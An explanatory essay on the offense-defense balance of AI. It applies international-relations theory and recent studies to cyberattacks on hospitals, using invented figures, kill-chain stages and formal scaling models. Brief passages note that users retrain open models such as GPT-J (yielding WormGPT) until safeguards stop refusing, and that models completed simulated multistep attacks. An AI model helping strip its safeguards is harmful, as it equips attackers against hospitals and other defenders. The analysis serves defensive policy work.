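# The Offense-Defense Balance of Advanced AI and Its Use in Defensive Policy

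## What is the offense-defense balance?

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, for a stated objective, attacker, defender and time. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1970s to help explain when states go to war. Writers on technology policy have since applied it to artificial intelligence, because an AI system that can find a flaw in a program, write a persuasive message or watch a network for intruders is useful to both sides of a conflict. If AI makes it easier to attack computer systems, public debate or water supplies than to protect them, governments have a reason to restrict it or to spend more on protection. If AI helps defenders more, governments have a reason to get it to them quickly. Most of the difficulty in assessing the balance is in defining what "easier" means and for whom.

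### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with the position of a householder, who can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other states' coasts and cut off their colonies. Because no world government enforces promises between states, even those that want nothing beyond what they already have may end up arming against each other.

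Jervis argues that how severe the dilemma is depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and on whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He then separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces it already has, a state does better to strike or to wait.

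The cost of defense relative to offense determines whether an arms race dies down. Suppose one dollar of defense offsets three dollars of offense. If a rival spends $9 million on a build-up, a state can offset it with $3 million, the rival can offset that with $1 million, and the race slows to a stop. If one dollar of defense offsets only one dollar of offense, the responses don't have to shrink.

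The timing question governs crises, and Jervis's main example is 1914. Bismarck's wars had been quick and fairly cheap, European leaders expected the next war to be the same, and both sides believed that whoever moved first could wreck the other's mobilization. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis remarks that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Their mistaken belief about the balance did the same damage as a real offensive advantage would have. Van Evera (1998) ran three historical case studies in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* and concluded that the perceived balance has even larger effects than the actual one.

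### The balance as a cost ratio

Later writers turned Jervis's dollar question into a definition. In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, argued for a narrow, technology-driven version in which the balance is the amount an attacker must invest to offset a given investment in defense. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed there. If the defender's forces cost $1 billion and the attacker would need $3 billion, the balance is 3:1 and favors defense.

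Van Evera calls a period "offense-dominant" when offense is easier than usual, because he thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending. He would therefore apply the term to a balance of 1.5:1 in a period when 3:1 is usual. Someone who went by the cost ratio alone would say the same balance favors defense, because it is above 1:1, even if they agreed with him on all the facts.

Van Evera also offers two ways to measure the balance. One is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with equal resources. The other is the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given probability of conquest. This required advantage also determines how much a surprise attack helps. A first strike that turns a 1:2 inferiority in forces into a 2:1 superiority gains attackers little if they need 3:1 to win, but it decides the war if they need only 1.5:1.

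### The vocabulary of a hospital network

The same questions arise for computer systems. A mid-sized hospital, for example, might have patient-record servers, email, a few hundred laptops, and a web portal through which radiologists log in from home. Its *attack surface* is all the points at which someone could attack it, including staff, such as a receptionist who opens email attachments.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use, such as a bug in the portal's software that lets a stranger skip the password check. An *exploit* is a working method of using the flaw, such as a short program that gains access by sending the portal a malformed request that triggers the bug. If a criminal gang knows about the bug and the company that makes the portal does not, the bug is a *zero-day*, because the company has had zero days to fix it.

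Once the company learns of the flaw, it can write a *patch*, a software change that removes the flaw. The patch protects only the systems where someone installs it. The hospital may well delay installing it, since that could mean taking the portal down during working hours.

Other computers in the hospital run the operating theatres' ventilation, the oxygen supply and the backup generators. Computers that control physical processes are called *operational technology*, and an intruder who gains access to them can do harm that restoring files won't undo. *Resilience* is the hospital's ability to keep working, or recover quickly, after an attack has succeeded. Paper charts, backups that staff have tried restoring, and an arrangement to send ambulances elsewhere all improve resilience, though they don't prevent intrusions.

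A *dual-use* technology can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes. For example, if an AI model reads the portal's code and spots the password bug, the company's engineers can use its output to write the patch, and the gang can use the same output to write the exploit.

### Why there is no single balance

Whether that model favors offense against the hospital depends on the attacker's objective. Copying patient records may take one working login and some patience. Shutting the hospital for a week also requires reaching the backups, and tampering with the ventilation requires technical knowledge that few gangs have. A tool could make the theft very easy and leave the sabotage about as hard as before.

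The balance also depends on the actors. A gang that wants ransom money can take it from any hospital, so it can try 500 of them and extort those that left the portal unpatched. If the exploit cost $100,000 to develop (an invented figure), that comes to $200 per hospital. A foreign intelligence service that wants one patient's file has to get into the particular hospital that holds it. Defenders also benefit from scale, since the software company writes one patch for all 500 hospitals, but each hospital's IT department has to install it.

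The offense-defense balance depends on the form of conflict, even between the same two opponents. In 1914 the armies believed that attacking had the advantage, but everyone knew, as Jervis notes, that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications ruled out a rush by sea. So the armies attacked each other while the navies prepared to defend. Similarly, a better email filter doesn't protect the hospital from an attack that uses the bug in its portal.

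The balance also changes over time. The hospital is helpless against the zero-day on Monday, has a patch available on Thursday, and is safe from that flaw once somebody installs it. Attackers and defenders can also switch roles during a conflict. In the First World War, the strength of the defense made it very hard for Britain and France to push Germany out of French territory, so a defensive advantage helped the side that had invaded. An intruder who has spent a month creating administrator accounts inside the hospital's network has a similar advantage, because the staff now have to force the intruder out.

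"Favors offense" is ambiguous. It can mean that attacks become cheaper, more frequent or more damaging, and any one of these can change without the others. Suppose the gang sends 1,000 scam emails a month and 1% of them yield a staff password, for a total of 10 passwords. AI then cuts the cost of writing each email by 90%, and the gang sends 10,000. AI also improves the hospital's filter, and the success rate drops to 0.1%. The gang still gets 10 passwords, so the number of break-ins hasn't changed even though attacks are cheaper and ten times as frequent. In another year, the number of break-ins might stay at 10 while the damage rises because one of them reaches the ventilation controls. Someone who counts attempts and someone who counts cancelled operations could report opposite trends and both be right.

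In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) reviewed two decades of debate over the military offense-defense balance and advised scholars to stop trying to define a single balance. He suggested that the world, a region and a pair of states may each have a different balance. This advice applies even more strongly to AI, because attackers include states, gangs and bored individuals, and their targets are even more varied.

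### From two rival states to society

Most of the theory above concerns two states, each able to attack the other. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, instead treat society as a whole as the defender, because releasing an advanced AI system has effects everywhere at once, on people who are no one's particular adversary. They call an AI application offensive when people design or use it to attack, exploit or disrupt, which puts society at more risk, and defensive when it protects, detects or responds, which makes society safer. They group the factors that push an AI system toward offense or defense into six elements, from its raw capabilities to the political setting.

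Looking beyond the two-state model is useful because that model does not fit a ransomware gang, which holds no territory and does not worry about the intentions of the hospital it attacks. The two-state model is also little help in analyzing a developer's decision about whether to publish an AI model, which can equip many attackers and defenders at once.

Applying the old theory to society as a whole loses some of its content. Jervis's dilemma arises because each side fears the other and each side's precautions increase that fear. Society as a whole has no outside rival to frighten, so the predictions about arms races and first strikes no longer follow, though they remain relevant to actual governments. An intelligence agency that keeps a zero-day secret for use against a foreign rival may make its own country more secure in Jervis's sense while leaving hospitals exposed to the same flaw.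 Adding up benefits and harms across society hides the conflict between these two effects.

The cost ratio is also harder to calculate for a society than for two states. Two states have two budgets that can at least be divided, but a society's defense spending is spread across hospitals, banks, software companies and households, each paying for its own protection and often for somebody else's. A country could also become safer on average while its small hospitals became easier to rob. Corsi and colleagues define offense-defense dynamics to include how easy offensive and defensive applications are to develop and deploy, how effective they are and how they affect society. These are different quantities, as the scam emails show, and the definition doesn't include a rule for combining them. Corsi and colleagues leave measurement to future work, so for now their paper can guide what an analyst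 examines but can't be used to determine whether offense or defense has the advantage.

### Is the concept too vague to use?

In a 1984 article on the offensive/defensive balance of military technology, the political scientist Jack Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical work. He observed that writers had used the same phrase to mean the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs, and the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis that is plausible under one of these meanings may be false or empty under another.

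Later definitions were also disputed. Van Evera's balance includes geography, social structure and alliances as well as technology and military doctrine. Critics whom Lynn-Jones summarizes replied that this is close to a tautology. If the balance includes nearly everything that decides whether an invasion would succeed, "war is more likely when conquest is easy" means little more than that states attack when they expect to win. Other critics objected that Glaser and Kaufmann's narrower ratio does not separate the balance from power and skill. The same objection would apply to the hospital. If a well-staffed hospital stops an attack that a short-staffed one does not, the difference in the measured ratio may be due to staffing, not AI.

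Researchers have also compared several definitions with the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars, and some found that the theory failed. At a conference at Harvard in 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that it was time to abandon the theory. This criticism seems to address the theory's boldest claim, which is about why wars start. Someone deciding whether a maker of hospital software should get early access to a bug-finding model needs only a measure of the balance, not that claim. The measure is easier to defend if it is defined narrowly.

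A separate objection is that technologies have no intrinsic balance. The British navy, for example, protected trade and threatened colonies with the same ships. Corsi and colleagues take this view of AI, arguing that pattern-recognition software can detect an intrusion or help an attacker evade detection, depending on how people develop, deploy and control it. They add that offensive applications often have an advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. The two claims are compatible if the advantage comes from the task and not the software, but Corsi and colleagues base the advantage on general considerations and do not measure it.

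The objection is strong against claims like "AI favors attackers" but much weaker against comparisons. Charles Glaser has suggested comparing what happens when both sides have a weapon with what happens when neither does, which is possible even for a perfectly dual-use tool. For example, we can compare how often the gang breaks in when both it and the portal's maker have the bug-finding model with how often it breaks in when neither has it. If the gang breaks in more often when both have the model, then the model helps offense in that contest, though its effect may differ elsewhere.

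A balance specified this precisely can be tested. For example, testers could ask whether a criminal group with $10,000 and no insider became more likely, between January 2025 and January 2026, to encrypt the record servers of a hospital that installs patches within 14 days. They could use either of Van Evera's two measures, fixing the budget at $10,000 and recording how often an attack on a replica of the network succeeds, or fixing the success rate and recording how much it costs to reach. Either test could show that the claim that AI has helped the attacker is false, which provides the testability Levy found missing.

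Military analysts still use this approach. *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, by Cogan and Panda, applies four indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann (cost, territorial goals, optimality and force employment) to the use of drones in Taiwan's defense against China. It finds that drones can help Taiwan by raising attrition and complicating an attacker's logistics, provided that Taiwan buys them cost-effectively, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine. No war has tested this assessment, but it is specific enough for events to contradict.

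Such precise results do not generalize well. In models that Garfinkel (2019) developed with Allan Dafoe, the advantage may shift from one side to the other as both spend more, even if the technology stays the same. A finding about a hospital that patches its software within 14 days is also weak evidence about a hospital that takes 90 days.

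## How can the balance be mapped in detail?

Results for one hospital may not hold for another, so assessing the balance takes many separate estimates. A granular map organizes these estimates by attacker, target, stage of attack, AI capability and time. Researchers have mostly worked on separate parts of this map, studying the properties of the AI system, the parties on each side, or the stages of an attack.

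### Properties of the AI system

Corsi and colleagues examined known offensive and defensive uses of AI to find the features that made them possible. They identified six elements, each with two dimensions.

| Element | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Raw capability potential | *Breadth*: how many kinds of task the system can do. *Depth*: how well it does them. |
| Accessibility and control | *Access level*: who may use the system, in what form and at what price. *Interaction complexity*: how finely users can steer it, from single questions to long exchanges. |
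| Adaptability | *Modifiability*: how easily people can retrain or alter it. *Knowledge transferability*: how easily they can move its abilities to new tasks or into another model, such as a smaller one. |
| Proliferation, diffusion and release methods | *Distribution control*: how the developer releases the system and how much control it keeps. *Reach and integration*: how easily the system runs on different hardware and fits into other software. |
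| Safeguards and mitigations | *Technical safeguards*: filters and training that make the system refuse harmful requests. *Monitoring and auditing*: checks on how people use it. |
| Sociotechnical context | *Geopolitical stability*: tension or cooperation between states. *Regulatory strength*: how mature the rules are and how well governments enforce them. |

AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has depth without much breadth. That depth can help a chemist find a new treatment, or help someone design a harmful biological agent. GPT-J is an example of reach because it was open, freely available and fairly small, with 6 billion parameters. Someone used it to create WormGPT, a model for cybercriminals.

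The elements affect one another, so one decision can change several of them. Open models spread faster than closed ones. A model that is easy to modify is harder to safeguard, because users can retrain it until it stops refusing. Regulation and international tension influence all the other elements, including how fast developers build new capabilities. If the developer of a bug-finding model publishes its parameters, the developer can no longer control who uses the model or see how they use it, and anyone can try to remove its safeguards.

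Corsi and colleagues identify access, safeguards and the sociotechnical context as leverage points, where a change has an outsized effect. Strong safeguards can neutralize threats even from a very capable model, and the context acts by influencing the other elements. Access is less straightforward because, as they acknowledge, tight control limits defensive uses as well as offensive ones. Restricting the bug-finding model would prevent some break-ins and some patches, so the effect on the balance depends on who loses access and who can find a substitute.

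They use disinformation as their worked example, describing how each of the twelve dimensions affects the production or detection of false content. A model with deep medical knowledge could write health misinformation that looks authentic even to professionals, and the same knowledge could help a detection system notice subtle errors. Propagandists can retrain an easily modified model to get past its filters, while defenders can retrain it to recognize new tactics. Some entries cover only one side. The entry on knowledge transferability, for example, describes small copies of a model spreading disinformation from phones but leaves out the small detection tools that could run on the same phones.

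The example has no weights, measurements or verdict, so the taxonomy works best as a checklist of what to record about the AI system in each row of a map. Corsi and colleagues suggest drawing the elements as a network, or simulating attackers and defenders as software agents. But a simulation also needs weights, which would have to come from real cases or experiments.

### Attackers, defenders and levels of AI

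The taxonomy treats society as a single defender, so it does not distinguish a large bank from a rural clinic. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists six types of attacker: nation-states, cybercriminals, cyberterrorists, hacktivists (who attack for a political or social cause), thrill seekers and insiders. It also lists five types of defender: national governments, critical infrastructure, large organizations, small and medium-sized organizations, and individuals. Lohn adds that the target and the defender may be different parties, since a hospital, for example, also depends on the companies that write its software and antivirus tools.

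He then describes five levels that AI might reach:

- *Status quo*: AI speeds up human practitioners but makes too many errors to work alone.
- *Reliable and independent*: it can do common, well-documented tasks without step-by-step supervision.
- *Expert*: it can choose its own course of action and match the best human specialists.
- *Hard limits*: it surpasses every human expert but still cannot do what mathematics or physics rules out, such as copying data faster than the connection allows.
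- *Breaking limits*: it overcomes even those limits. Lohn considers this unlikely and leaves it out of the analysis.

Access to AI comes in three degrees. In the first, a few organizations hold the best systems and restrict who uses them. In the second, a few organizations provide the systems but have little control over how they are used, because they have too many customers to police or because customers can switch to a less scrupulous provider. In the third, the systems have spread so widely that nobody can restrict them.

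Lohn applied these categories to nine arguments from the literature for a defensive advantage in cyberspace, nine for an offensive advantage, and 48 general propositions about cyber conflict that other scholars had collected. He asked how AI might strengthen or weaken each, using lists of AI's possible strengths and weaknesses to brainstorm.

One of the nine defensive arguments is that defenders design the network they defend. At the status quo level, AI can probably help a moderately skilled technician configure a hospital's systems more safely. If expert-level AI became widely available, the hospital could configure them about as well as a large bank does, and it might become a harder target than the bank because its attack surface is smaller. But attackers would have expert-level AI too, and Lohn cites the common view that the best attackers can breach any target given enough time. Defenders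 might still have the advantage if their AI found and fixed most of the usable flaws first.

With six attackers, five defenders, the four levels in scope and three degrees of access, a complete grid would have 360 cells. Lohn discusses a level or an actor where it changes the argument instead of filling in the whole grid, and he ends with 44 expected effects of AI and no overall total. He calls the assessments preliminary and uncertain, which seems right, since the method produces hypotheses about particular cells, not measurements.

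The levels are also hard to use in a map. "Status quo" meant something different in 2025 from what it means now, so each level needs to be defined by the tasks a system can or cannot complete. Lohn also expects uneven progress. AI might discover vulnerabilities at expert level while its code generation remains unreliable, so a map needs a separate level for each task.

### Stages of an attack

The kill chain lists the tasks in a cyberattack. In the defense company Lockheed Martin's version, an attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), builds a tool (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery), uses a flaw to run it (exploitation), plants software that stays on the system (installation), communicates with that software (command and control), and finally steals, encrypts or destroys something (actions on objectives). ATT&CK, a framework from the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, sorts attacker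 behavior into fourteen categories that need not occur in a fixed order.

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) explains that the stages matter because AI may greatly speed up some of them and leave others almost unchanged. Single steps in a cyberattack can already run at machine speed. But sophisticated operations have typically taken months of human planning, so making a fast step faster saves little time if the planning takes as long as before.

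In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tried to find the expensive steps in cyberattacks. The researchers, who work at Google, asked ten of the company's offensive-security experts how many working days a colleague of median skill would need, without AI, to repeat each phase of thirteen damaging attacks since 2010. The attacks included the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. The experts gave their estimates as ranges, which the team converted into dollars at a salary of $500,000. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

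Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%. These shares limit how much AI can save at each stage. If AI eliminated the resources needed for weaponization and changed nothing else, an attack with the average shares would still need 64% of its original resources, and reconnaissance would account for 30% of what remained.

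The averages come from a small sample of attacks that the team chose for their exceptionally high impact, and a single attack can dominate an average. The last stage costs $525,000 on average with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it. A gang that downloads a ready-made exploit for an unpatched device spends almost nothing on weaponization, so weaponization, the most common bottleneck in famous attacks, may not be a bottleneck in ordinary ones.

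A stage can also be cheap but likely to fail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, assume that an attacker has to succeed at every stage they include. The chance of overall success is then the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the one before:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × ...

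Suppose, with invented figures, that a gang has a 90% chance of entering a hospital's network, then a 40% chance of spreading to the record servers, and a one-in-three chance of encrypting both the servers and their backups. Its overall chance of success is 12%. AI that makes entry certain raises this only to about 13%, while AI that doubles the chance of spreading raises it to 24%. For this gang, testing how well a model spreads through a network is therefore more informative than testing how well it breaks in.

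Murray and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks are more complicated than this rule assumes. An attacker may partly succeed at a stage, or use an optional step that improves the odds. The product is still a reasonable first approximation, and it makes clear which number a critic should dispute.

The map should also include defensive uses of AI. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) pairs offensive and defensive uses at every stage of the kill chain and concludes that AI agents do not inherently favor either side. But the paired uses may not be equally strong, and defenders' work only partly matches the attacker's stages. Withers divides that work into prevention, detection, response and recovery, and active defense, such as setting up decoy systems. Much of recovery takes place after the kill chain has ended, so a map of attack stages alone would leave out resilience.

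### One row of a map

Suppose a criminal group wants to encrypt a regional hospital's patient-record servers and demand a ransom. Hospital staff log in from home through a remote-access device, and the hospital has not installed a patch that the device's maker has published. One of the nine scenarios in Murray and colleagues closely resembles this case. In that scenario, attackers in the middle of a five-level scale of capability enter a small organization through an internet-facing application, steal its data and encrypt its systems. The scenario's targets include healthcare organizations.

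The row starts with the conditions that must stay fixed: the attacker, target, objective, entry point, AI tools available to each side, and date. It then needs an indicator for each cell. The entries below are invented, and each gives a low, most likely and high value.

| Cell | Indicator | Where the evidence could come from | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack cost | The group's working days from choosing the hospital to encrypting its servers, with purchases listed separately | Expert estimates, timed exercises | 5, 15, 40 days |
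| Success rate | Share of attempts that encrypt the record servers within 30 days | Attacks by testers on a replica of the network | 5%, 12%, 30% |
| Time to exploit | Days from the patch's release to the first working exploit | Incident records, timed tests | 1, 5, 20 days |
| Time to patch | Days from the patch's release to its installation on the device | The hospital's maintenance log | 10, 30, 90 days |
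| Loss | Repair costs and lost income in dollars, with cancelled operations counted separately | Accounts, hospital records | $1, $4, $15 million |
| Recovery time | Days until every ward can use electronic records again | Past incidents, recovery drills | 3, 14, 60 days |

Attack cost is hard to estimate, partly because wages vary. Lohn reports that estimates for offensive operations span six orders of magnitude, the equivalent of a range from $100 to $100 million. Rodriguez and colleagues used a salary of $500,000, or about $2,000 per working day. A criminal who would accept a tenth of that could do the same work for a tenth of the cost. The map should therefore record working days, so that readers can apply their own wage.

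The two times are most useful together. If an exploit appears five days after the patch and the hospital installs the patch on day 30, the device is exposed for 25 days. AI that cuts the exploit time to one day extends this to 29 days, an increase of 16%. For a hospital that patches in seven days, the same AI extends the exposure from two days to six. A hospital that patches in three days goes from no exposure to two days. Faster exploit writing therefore increases exposure proportionally more for hospitals that patch quickly, although the slow one remains exposed for much longer. If AI helped the slow hospital patch in ten days, its exposure would fall to nine days even against the faster exploit.

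For the loss cell, Rodriguez and colleagues warn that companies may overstate losses, because some revenue moves elsewhere instead of disappearing, and that harm to suppliers and customers may go uncounted. A hospital that sends patients to a neighboring hospital loses income that the neighbor gains, but the patients still wait longer. Murray and colleagues express all harm in dollars for simplicity, though they note that attacks can kill people. A separate count of cancelled operations records some of the harm to patients.

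Recovery time shows why ranges matter. Murray and colleagues combine estimates of such quantities using a PERT distribution. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. For the invented entry, the mean is (3 + 56 + 60) / 6, or about 20 days. A planner who used only the most likely value, 14 days, would on average run short of paper charts and extra staff.

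Each row also needs the number of attempted attacks, which the six cells do not include. Murray and colleagues calculate annual risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the harm. If four groups each attack this hospital once every two years, with a 12% chance of success and a $4 million loss per success, the expected loss is $960,000 a year. AI that doubled the number of attempts would double this figure even if all six cells stayed the same.

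Charles Glaser's comparison requires filling in the row twice, once with AI on both sides and once with AI on neither. Murray and colleagues do only part of this, because they vary the attackers' AI but not the defenders'. Seven of their nine scenarios show higher risk with the AI of late 2025 than without it. But they had excluded scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so the result is not evidence that AI raises the risk of seven in nine kinds of attack.

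Mapping the balance in detail also requires many expert estimates. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to make 50, covering ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability. At that rate, the 360 combinations in Lohn's categories would require 18,000 estimates per expert. Murray and colleagues reduced the work by choosing common and realistic scenarios, merging similar ones, and using language models to simulate experts. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts sometimes estimated less than a tenth of the increase in risk that the human experts did, so they do not yet seem to be a safe substitute.

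### Weak evidence and stale entries

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security services. Rodriguez and colleagues used Google's threat-intelligence records and data from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. Murray and colleagues combined material from the press, governments, police, security vendors and consultancies. Vendors see attacks that nobody else sees, but mostly at organizations that can afford their services, and they benefit when threats look serious. Records of how attackers used Google's Gemini also leave out attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

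Surveys have a different weakness because they measure perceptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a chart from a World Economic Forum survey of 409 respondents in 57 countries about preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A hospital director may feel well prepared without ever having tried to restore the backups, so a survey answer shouldn't go in the recovery-time cell unless it is labeled as a perception.

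A consistent dataset of past cyber operations would help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes one that would record the capabilities used, the attacker's objectives, the state of the defenses and the outcome. This information is now scattered across incident reports, academic case studies and intelligence products that are hard to compare. Until such a dataset exists, analysts could at least note in each cell whether the entry comes from incidents, tests, expert judgment or a survey, and who supplied it.

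Test results may not carry over to real attacks. Withers judged in September 2025 that AI was improving faster in controlled cyber tests than in real operations. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), AI scored nine out of nine against a single planted target when it worked inside a purpose-built framework, and zero out of nine when it worked autonomously. The framework had been revised five times against that same target, and the paper acknowledges that the result does not generalize. Tests may understate what a skilled gang could do if they lack good supporting software, or overstate it if the target is familiar. Testing on several networks that the developers have never seen would reduce both errors.

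Ranges help with this kind of uncertainty only if their width reflects how uncertain the estimates are. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each expert, they checked whether the ranges were wider when the expert's best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts gave narrow ranges even when they disagreed with most of the group. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Comparisons between cells are probably safer to use than the values themselves, although an error in only one cell would distort its comparisons too.

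Maps also go out of date within months. In September 2025, Withers described AI's ability to carry out complex, multistep cyber operations on its own as only nascent. On 30 April 2026, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model from a second developer had completed a 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Success in a simulation doesn't show that the model could attack a real target such as a hospital, but a map entry that assumed AI could handle only separate steps would have needed revision.

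The simplest remedy is to date each entry. Rodriguez and colleagues propose something like an inflation index, in which analysts keep a "basket" of typical attacks and regularly measure how AI changes the cost of each. Murray and colleagues tie their estimates to scores on standard tests, so an analyst can look up a new estimate when a better model appears. This stops working once models solve every task in the test. Scores on Cybench, one of the two tests they use, rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by October 2025. The baseline also becomes outdated, since it relies largely on data from years when few attackers used AI. It would be sensible to review each entry after a fixed period, or sooner if a model passes a test that earlier models failed or a new kind of incident occurs.

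### Who should see the map?

A current list of slow-patching hospitals with long recovery times would show a ransomware gang where to strike and who might be desperate enough to pay. The harm from publishing it depends on what the gang could learn anyway. A gang can scan the internet for remote-access devices and sometimes identify a device's software version from its response. It usually can't tell from outside whether a hospital has tested its backups, so recovery time is often more sensitive than patching speed.

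Tiered disclosure means giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public version might contain methods, definitions and broad ranges for a class such as regional hospitals. The health ministry and the sector's security teams might see figures by region and product. Each hospital would see all of its own figures, because its staff have to install patches and practice recovery.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, because few people can correct a figure that only a ministry sees. Murray and colleagues publish detailed numbers partly so that other experts can identify exactly where they disagree. Publishing old entries after hospitals have fixed the weaknesses would let outsiders check the estimates against what happened. Some weaknesses take years to fix, so the ministry would need independent reviewers who can see the restricted figures for those.

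## Who gains when attackers and defenders both get better AI?

Suppose a better bug-finding model reaches both a criminal gang and the company that makes a hospital's remote-access portal, and each now finds twice as many flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that such gains often don't cancel out. In their models of ground invasions and software flaws, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

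### Success as a function of effort

Garfinkel and Dafoe start with a contest success function, a formula giving an attack's expected success from the efforts of attacker and defender:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the expected value of S, the chosen measure of success. Investments can be in dollars or in units of capability, such as the number of flaws a team can find. Success can be a yes-or-no outcome or an amount, such as the number of hospitals the gang gets into.

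The function yields two measures of the balance. *Ratio-for-success* fixes the result the attacker wants, S*, and compares the two sides' investments:

ratio-for-success = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

This is the inverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio, so 3:1 becomes one third and a higher value means an easier attack. *Success-from-a-ratio* fixes the ratio of investments, R* = D/A, and gives the result the attacker can expect, F(D/R*, D). When R* is 1, the two sides invest equally, much as in Van Evera's test of an aggressor with comparable resources.

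Both measures can change as D grows. Lynn-Jones's definition rules this out, because it implies that if $3 million of offense overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million must overcome $2 million. But an army can go around a wall that covers half a border, for example, so a wall twice as long is far more than twice as useful. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

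### A portal with ten flaws

Their software model applies the same idea to zero-days. It assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other, that no new flaws appear, and that each unit of effort yields one expected discovery until none are left.

If the portal has N flaws, the attacker finds min(N, A) of them, meaning A or N, whichever is smaller. The defender misses a share (N − min(N, D))/N. A flaw becomes a zero-day only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, so:

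expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both double their effort from 2 to 4, the attacker's haul rises from 1.6 to 2.4, but when both go from 5 to 10, it falls from 2.5 to zero.

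Ratio-for-success rises and falls in the same way. To find one zero-day on average, the attacker needs an effort of 2 when the defender's effort is 5, and 5 when the defender's is 8. Once the defender's effort passes 9, no amount of searching achieves this, because fewer than one flaw is left on average.

An attacker with more resources gains sooner but loses the advantage at the same point. If an intelligence agency always puts in ten times the company's effort, the number of zero-days it has peaks at nine, when the company's effort is 1. The agency still has none once the company has found all ten flaws.

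In this model, AI counts as extra effort. A tool that doubles the number of flaws an engineer finds in a day has the same effect as doubling the number of engineers. Technology can also create new forms of conflict or change the function F itself, and those effects are harder to foresee. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, explain that people work out the tactics for a new weapon partly by trial and error, whereas growth in the quantity of an existing weapon may follow regular patterns.

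### Gaps and saturation

Two mechanisms produce the rise and fall. *Gap exploitation* dominates at low effort, when each side has found only a few flaws and the two sets rarely overlap. *Defensive saturation* dominates once the defender has covered so much of the attack surface that few gaps remain.

The invasion model works in the same way. Suppose a border has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops, and an attacker has to outnumber the defender by more than two to one to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops at a few points. With two units on each side, the attacker sends one unit to each of two points, where each faces 0.2 units of defenders, and gets a total of 1.2 units through. With four units on each side, it gets 0.8 through, and with five it gets none. Because defenders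 have an advantage in combat, they need only enough troops to fill half the line, whereas the software company has to find every flaw.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, though the pattern can also arise without them:

- *Local defense superiority*: if the defender fully covers a point, attacks there almost always fail.
- *Defensive saturation*: above some level of investment, the defender fully covers every point.
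- *Gap exploitation*: at some lower level, the attacker is likely to succeed at one point or more.
- *Aggregative success*: the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds anywhere, and almost nothing if it fails everywhere.

Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, dividing them evenly. If P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship, then:

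expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

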